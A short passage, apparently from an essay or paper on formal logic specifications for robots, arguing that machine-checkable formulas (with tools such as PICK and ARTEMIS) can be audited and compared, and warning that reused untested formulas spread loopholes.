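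The experiments give little evidence that people can judge a formula by reading it, but they do little to weaken this reply. PICK works because a computer can take two formulas and find a run that satisfies one and violates the other. Nobody can do that reliably with an instruction such as "keep the room clean", or with a neural network that assigns rewards. Similarly, Bacchiani could audit 173 published specifications because their designers had written them in a form that a computer could analyse.

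Reusing a formula is valuable if somebody has tested it first. The restricted English in ARTEMIS has a fixed translation into logic, so engineers don't have to remember to write "always" each time. But if a team copies an untested formula from one robot to the next, any loophole in it carries over to each new robot.
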